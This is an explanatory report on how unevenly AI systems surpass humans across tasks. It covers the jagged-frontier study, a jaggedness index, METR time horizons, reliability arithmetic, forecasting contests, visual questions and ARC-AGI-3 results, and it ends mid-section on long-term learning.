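# Uneven AI Progress: Which Abilities AI Surpasses Humans In Last, and What This Means for Human Oversight

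## What does it mean for AI to surpass humans unevenly?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems surpass people at some kinds of work earlier than others, and the order often has little to do with how hard people find the work. On November 20, 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify a mathematical argument step by step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had found every step valid. *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026) reports that some people wondered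 whether this was the beginning of superintelligence.

In the same month, researchers at Google published a test of easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from more than one company got it wrong (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*).

The systems on both sides of this contrast are large language models, which produce text and now usually take in images too. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center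 at Georgetown University, credits reinforcement learning with the rapid progress in mathematics and coding, because a reliable score is easy to compute there. Researchers compare models with one another, or with people, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

The usual word for this unevenness is jaggedness, which means how far an AI system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human pattern. Dominic Coey's essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) points out that people are uneven too, but institutions have long practice with human unevenness. His example of a combination of abilities that would be alien in a person is a system that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging the asker's intentions.

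In the Google test, models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people did worse on. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest categories, but people found them easy. This resembles Moravec's paradox, the older claim that what is hard for people tends to be easy for computers and vice versa. The test is limited evidence for a general law, though, because it covers only 19 categories and its questions were written to trip up models.

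Other writers use "jaggedness" more loosely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds from the recent literature, including larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain tests and accuracy falling when a model reasons for longer. Those are irregularities in how models respond to more computing or more difficulty, and they can be identified without comparing models with people.

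### Where the phrase "jagged frontier" comes from

The phrase comes from a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting it.

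Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks for a new product, from generating ideas to writing marketing copy. The researchers judged these tasks to be within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher in quality. The other consultants worked on a business case in which they used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

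Both assignments were ordinary consulting work, with nothing obvious to show the consultants which side of the frontier each was on. Toner describes Mollick's diagram of this, in which a smooth dashed line joins tasks that seem about equally hard to people. A jagged line marks what AI can do, and it falls outside the dashed line in some places and inside it in others. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later helped spread the term.

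The experiment measured people working with AI, so the 19 points are a loss in joint performance, probably from misplaced trust, and not a direct measure of GPT-4 alone. They also don't show how common such traps are, since the researchers went looking for one. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, as Harvard (2026) notes, when GPT-4 was long out of date. The figures are therefore dated, but it is still hard to tell from how a task looks whether AI can do it.

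### Four things "surpass" can mean

A crossover is the point at which AI outperforms a specified human baseline on a specified kind of task. The baseline is the group of people AI is compared with, such as average adults, working professionals or the best living experts. Even when the baseline and task are specified, "outperforms" can mean that AI has done the task once, does it reliably, does it more cheaply than people, or has replaced the people who used to do it.

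For some tasks, an AI needs to succeed only once. A single correct proof settles a conjecture, however many attempts failed before it, provided that somebody can check the proof easily. Coey says the same of a search for a drug or material with particular properties. By this standard, models have nearly solved even the Google test. Given four tries at each question, each of the top five models answered 97% to 98% of the questions correctly at least once.

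Reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds across repeated attempts and small changes to a task, is harder to achieve than a high score on a single try. Kelly and colleagues measured it by writing each question in four closely related versions and estimating, from six tries at each version, how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this measure. Small differences between models also widen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points on sixteen.

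People scored 90.8% on one try at the original version of each question, below the leading models' score across all versions. So on single attempts at "easy" questions, the best models may already have passed the typical volunteer, who worked for about a minute with pen and paper. Nobody tested people on the sixteen-fold version, so we don't know whether AI has surpassed them in reliability. Both scores are also harder to interpret because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it. The human score was 80.3% before they dropped questions that were flawed or that people found hard.

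### The arithmetic of reliability

Small error rates matter more in longer jobs. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
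| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a benchmark of single steps, a system that scores 99% and one that scores 99.9% are less than one point apart, and most readers would call both finished. On a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row, the first system fails most of the time, while the second succeeds about nine times in ten. A small gain near the top of the scale can therefore suddenly make much longer tasks feasible.

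The formula rests on assumptions that often fail in real work, including that errors are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single tries correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen tries right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its measured score was 92.4%. The score was higher because the errors were concentrated in a few questions that the model repeatedly got wrong, while it answered the rest correctly nearly every time. This helps anyone who can tell in advance which questions those are. But among the better models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, so a model that correctly counts the mugs in one picture may still miscount them in the next.

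The other assumption is that nobody corrects errors. If a system, or a person supervising it, catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of completing a 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%. People get through long projects in much the same way, by noticing the mistakes they constantly make and fixing them.

A success rate measures only part of what engineers mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four dimensions from safety-critical engineering: whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change, whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and how bad the consequences are when it does. They conclude that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, and that testers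 must measure the two separately.

### Cost and replacement

An AI system may do a task well and still cost more than a person. Public figures on this are scarce. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, more than most researchers earn. But one researcher may run many agents at once, so without knowing how much work the agents finish, we can't tell whether they cost more per task than a person would.

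Failed attempts also add to the cost. If an attempt costs c, checking the result costs v, and attempts succeed independently with probability p, a usable result costs (c + v)/p on average. At a success rate of 46%, that means paying for a little over two attempts and as many checks per result. When checking takes an expert an afternoon, v can make up most of the total.

According to Udinmwen's report on OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. Two months earlier, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled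 researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but it had strong reasons to automate research and the means to do so, and it had not replaced its researchers.

Part of the explanation is that a job is rarely a list of separate tasks. Toner describes a colleague who manages grant money at her university. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, work from partly outdated guidance documents, and know whom to phone for an exception and how to stay on good terms with them. No single part of this is intellectually difficult, but very little of it exists in a form that anyone could paste into a model.

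Coey models this by treating a job's output as the product of how well each of its tasks goes. In an invented example, a job has three tasks. AI succeeds at them 99%, 99% and 40% of the time, and a person 80%, 80% and 90%. AI alone completes the job 39% of the time and the person alone 58%, although AI is better at two of the three tasks. If the employer can give each task to whoever does it better, the job is completed 88% of the time. If the tasks can't be separated, the person is still the better choice. So an occupation can survive after AI surpasses people at most of its tasks, but a firm that finds a way to separate the tasks can change that without any improvement in AI.

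There may be work for people even where AI is better at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Who should do a task depends on what each party gives up by doing it. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or carry out 10 inspections, while a person can write two reports or carry out one inspection. The system gives up ten reports for each inspection and the person gives up only two, so total output is higher if the person inspects, despite being ten times slower at it. This argument depends on AI time being scarce. It gives no reason to hire anyone once running another copy of the system costs less than employing the person, and even when it holds, the wage may not be good.

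### Why "last" has no single answer

Which ability AI surpasses humans in last therefore depends on what "surpass" means. AI has already met the standard for counting mugs if one success is enough, and perhaps also if the standard is an average volunteer's single attempt. If the standard is never miscounting, the problem remains open. Reliability hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because a single correct proof would settle it.

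The order in which AI surpasses humans at different tasks can also depend on which humans it is compared with. Coey imagines an AI that reproduces Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists knew in 1904 but is still worse at selling business software than the best human. The same AI might have surpassed the average salesperson years earlier.

He also objects to judging progress by whatever AI does worst. If abilities are very uneven, the average will be far beyond the human level by the time the weakest ability reaches it, so people relying on this seemingly cautious test will be warned late. The objection is strong for anyone trying to anticipate what AI can do. But Coey grants that the worst case is still what matters for someone deciding whether to leave a system alone with a task where one mistake is irreversible.

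## How is the unevenness measured, and is it shrinking?

Measuring how uneven an AI system's abilities are requires a common scale for tasks as different as algebra and counting mugs. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) uses the variation among people as that scale.

### The jaggedness index

The method, which comes from Google DeepMind, starts with a list of tasks and a group of people who have done them. For each task, μ is the people's average score and σ is their standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person lands from the average. The model's score x then becomes a z-score:

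z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person, whether the task's scores come in points or percentages. Some z-scores would be enormous, since computers can do things that people barely can. The method therefore clips every z-score at a cap, C. If C is 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

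J = √[ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N ]

J is 0 when the model leads or trails people by the same margin on every task, and it can't exceed C. Because J measures only spread, readers also need the average z-score to tell whether the model performs well.

Morris and colleagues work through an example using two tests and two Google models that newer ones have since replaced. The first test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

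| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. That is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so by these figures the newer model is better on average and less uneven.

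### Why a falling index can mislead

Two tasks can't show much about a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The result could also hardly have been different, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 13.20 out of 15 in the math contest. A successor could gain at most 0.5 standard deviations there, compared with 2.6 on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47, however uneven it might be on harder questions.

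Clipping has a similar effect even where a test has no ceiling. Suppose a model's true z-scores are 3 in math and 0 in vision, and its successor's are 10 and 1. The gap between the two abilities has tripled, but with a cap of 3, the 10 counts as 3 and J falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Once every score has passed the cap, J is 0 however much the scores differ. Some cap is still necessary, because otherwise one extreme score could dominate J. Morris and colleagues suggest setting it at a recognizable human level, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3), which makes the cap easier to interpret but doesn't remove the problem. This matters because they also suggest treating changes in J as a safety warning.

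J also depends on which people the AI is compared with. In the example, the math baseline is a group of experts, while the puzzle baseline is closer to the general public. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's math score would probably hit a cap of 3, raising its J from 1.50 to about 2.0.

The list of tasks matters just as much. If the example had included nine more math tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well, J would have been 0.87, even though the model was the same. Lists of cognitive abilities usually have ten to twenty entries, but one European catalog of work skills has about 14,000, and there is no obviously correct way to choose among these lists.

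### Profiles of abilities

Other researchers report a profile of separate scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from about a century of intelligence-test results. Each ability counts for 10 points, which testers award based on how an AI does on small tasks adapted from tests for people.

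| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

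The total doubled in two years, but the standard deviation across the ten scores rose slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1. Three abilities didn't improve at all, and one of them, the ability to keep learning from new experience, stayed at zero. Both models are now old, so the table is better evidence about how progress was distributed than about what AI can do today. Since no ability can score above 10, the spread in scores will have to narrow eventually, even if the best abilities keep improving faster than the rest.

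Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard by describing what well-educated people can usually do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing people as well as AI systems. Its framework, also from Google DeepMind, covers ten faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, attention, learning and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms. The tasks would stay private so that developers couldn't train on them, and outsiders would audit the results.

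This would be a much better basis for tracking the gaps than two benchmarks whose human baselines come from different kinds of people, but so far it is a plan. Burnell and colleagues present profiles of imaginary systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Percentiles also have a ceiling, so a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same score as one that beats them all a hundredfold.

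In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, described a way to build profiles from existing tests. They had a language model label how much benchmark questions demand of 18 capabilities, from 0 for a capability the question doesn't require to 5 for a level that only a small minority of people would reach. From the questions a system got right and wrong, they estimated the level at which it starts to fail. They compare this to knowing that a high jumper can clear two meters, which predicts the next jump better than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts.

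They then asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each capability matters in their work, and combined the answers with the profiles of six AI systems. The resulting scores show how well a system's strengths match what a job needs most, but not whether the system is good enough to do the job. The systems varied more across capabilities than across model families. If that holds more widely, an employer can't expect to fill the gaps in one company's model by buying another company's. Because the human levels come from the researchers' judgment, not from tests of workers, the profiles don't yet show where AI stands relative to the people it might replace.

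### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has followed many models over several years by using human working time as its scale. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

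p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people time t, h is its 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The average β on METR's original tasks was about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people about 8 hours.

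Extending the same curve to 99% gives about 12 minutes, but that figure is unreliable. A note by one of the method's creators, published by METR in January 2026, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, the measured 99% horizon would be zero for every model.

An AI with a 40-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work unattended for 40 hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do. It also can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in a week. METR's human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack.

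Even among these fairly similar tasks, length doesn't fully determine whether AI succeeds. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate can hide a good deal of unevenness within a single field.

### How far apart the domains are

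METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and math contests, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model that could handle a 100-minute programming task could handle only a minute or two of ordinary computer use. They were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. In one benchmark's own error analysis, 75% of failures were due to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because horizons were also short on a test that gave models the contents of web pages as text.

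Self-driving improved much more slowly. The horizon for Tesla's system, measured by a separate method, doubled about every 20 months. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold while Tesla's doubles, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 16.

The comparison has large gaps. Several benchmarks had no measured human times, and METR often had to infer a horizon from a single overall score. Benchmarks also favor tasks that are cheap to run and grade, which are the easiest to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost entirely missing from the comparison. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate.

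The time-horizon method doesn't work in some domains. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so an "hour-long video" horizon would mean little.

### The latest figures

In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 followed within weeks at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals widened because the newest models could do nearly all the tasks, so few tasks could distinguish between them. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected one modeling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

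On November 20, METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had given a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year.

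The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. Nine days after the update, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The trend could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled testers, which the reanalysis couldn't check.

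A harsher criticism is that the trend doesn't carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates METR's chart to September 2026 and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure OpenAI has released for work inside the company, and 177 times Google's equivalent. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a composite index of benchmarks, and critics have objected to the index and suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible. The 80% success threshold also makes the companies' figures look especially short. At 50%, OpenAI's internal horizon is probably a couple of hours, since its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. That is still far below a working week, and it fits METR's finding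 that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Are the gaps closing?

Most of the evidence suggests that every domain is improving but the gaps between them are not shrinking. In METR's 2025 comparison, computer use improved about as fast as software but did not catch up, and self-driving fell further behind, though no domain had stalled. The abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' table moved slightly further apart. The only measure that fell was J for the two Gemini models, and it could hardly have risen or stayed level.

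The November tasks suggest that a gap also remains between verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and objectively, and open-ended tasks, whose results can't. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is behind on such work, but not how fast it is improving. Models could be getting much better at designing evaluations and still score zero until one of their designs is good enough to use.

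A weaker domain can also seem to be catching up when it is only improving at an ordinary rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, its horizon could rise quickly through that range and appear to catch up with software without much gain in ability. But Fithian's result comes from software tasks, and other domains may have this easy stretch at different task lengths or not at all.

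A gap between two domains can stay the same as a ratio and still shrink in calendar time. A 50-fold difference in horizons is about 5.6 doublings. At the average pace from 2019 to early 2025, one doubling every seven months, the slower domain was more than three years behind. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 20 months behind, provided that it has sped up too.

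## Which thinking tasks do people still do better?

By late 2026, people had few clear leads left over AI in short, self-contained thinking tasks with a right answer. Their larger advantages are probably in learning over weeks of work and deciding what is worth working on, but the evidence on both is limited.

### Mathematics and software

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. AI has also helped to solve a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released a solution in September. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

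The Riemann proof was joint work between a person and an AI. According to Alpöge's account in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search toward a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. On the same day, people working without AI announced their own proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader conjecture that Alpöge's work also covers (*The Wire*, AI Forecast Ledger, 2026). So it remains open whether AI working alone has passed the best mathematicians at proving theorems, though it has clearly passed nearly everyone else.

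AI's record in software is more mixed. The best agents can finish some programming jobs that take a person a working week, and OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Yet OpenAI's agents failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks it set them in inference software. The company's engineers presumably do better, since they built that software, but there is no published human score on the same tasks.

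### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of judgment because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI programs (bots) estimate the probabilities of future events. In summer 2025, a Metaculus bot that used Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A year later, on August 20, a bot named laertes led the contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places. No AI had won before, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an October report by the news agency AFP.

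The Cup rewards persistence as well as judgment. The bot that came 37th in 2025 was one of 51 contestants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and so were all 36 contestants who beat it. Answering hundreds of questions and keeping the answers up to date is much easier for software than for someone with a job.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions. The score is the bots' average lead per question, so a negative score means the professionals did better.

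| Season | Bots' lead over professionals (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to count as a human lead. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Working back from the p-value gives a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either team could still be modestly better. But the professionals' 20-point lead of mid-2025 has disappeared, most of it in less than a year.

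Near-parity also depends on picking the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. When Wilson ranked everyone individually over a single summer, people took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

Results on another test, ForecastBench, are similar. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model. The Brier score is an average of squared errors, so lower is better. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which created the test, judged that AI had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

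Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while good forecasters can recognize an overreaction and leave their forecasts unchanged. It also says that no language model has matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. Its claim that Metaculus's professional forecasters keep beating bots "by a large margin" is no longer true.

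People may have a firmer lead on conditional forecasts, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These matter more for policy than ordinary forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was improving gradually and still trailed top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. A new test is in progress.

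Neither people nor AI systems are good at forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

### Seeing what is in a picture

Until very recently, people's clearest lead over AI on short tasks was in reporting what is in a picture. The best evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept 136 of their 315 candidate questions and added three close variants of each, for a total of 544 questions, 316 of which include an image.

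The test gives a model sixteen tries at each question, spread across four versions. The model's ceiling, or what it can do at its best, is the share of questions it answers correctly at least once. Its floor, or what users can count on every time, is the share it answers correctly all sixteen times. The top eleven of the 18 models had ceilings of 100%. Even the top five, which scored 96% to 98% on a single try, had floors averaging only about 86%, and the eleventh model's floor was 68%.

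A low floor can come from random slips or from blind spots. A user can reduce random slips by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help with blind spots. Across all 18 models, random slips and blind spots each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall. Giving the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, four tries at a question instead of one raised its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its shortfall came from blind spots. The 100% ceiling doesn't reveal these blind spots because a model gets full credit for answering any one of the four versions.

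Switching to another model doesn't always help either. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial question, although they rarely failed the other three versions.

Misreading an image caused 73% of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the usual solution to a well-known puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. These shares are approximate because an AI model sorted the errors, but a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

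More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with symbols. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its floor on math and symbol questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision questions it rose from 66.8% to 69.9%.

New models have helped much more. The table gives the floors of two pairs of successive models, all released after late July 2026.

| Model | Math and symbols | Vision |
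|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |

In both pairs, the gap between math and vision roughly halved, partly because GPT-6 Astra had little room left to improve in math. But the vision score also rose substantially, from 30.5% to 62.4%.

The best model may even have passed the typical volunteer here. People got 84% of the vision questions right in the original, larger set. GPT-6.2 Astra got 90% of the questions right on all sixteen tries, so its accuracy on a single try must be at least that high. The comparison is loose, since the larger set included harder questions and some flawed ones. It also covers only still images, many of them AI-generated, so it gives little evidence of how well a model can follow what happens in a busy room.

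*HumanSightBench* (2026), a second test from November, has 2,876 short-answer questions about images, from reading text to visual tracking. The questions are based on what people find easy, and the models again showed consistent weaknesses, so the problem isn't limited to one set of trick questions.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

People also used to be far better than AI at working out something new without instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, tests this with turn-based games in which players must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. When ARC Prize (2026), the organization behind the test, launched it in March, people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

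The human score of 100% means that people could solve every game, not that a typical person could. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 2 of 12 testers finished every level of one game, while 9 of 13 finished every level of another.

ARC Prize also counts the actions a player needs, to gauge how much experience it takes to learn a game. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among only those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people even when it won.

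People are probably still far cheaper than AI. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for about 1,470 human attempts at a game. In skill, though, AI went from almost complete failure to beating successful human players in about six months.

The games still test only a narrow kind of novelty. Their rules never change, each has a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A new employee has to learn rules that change and goals that colleagues disagree about. ARC Prize itself says solving the games is not proof of AGI.

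### Retaining lessons over weeks

People are usually much better at a job after a month than on their first day. AI systems have been weak at this kind of learning. Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI models with a well-educated adult, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

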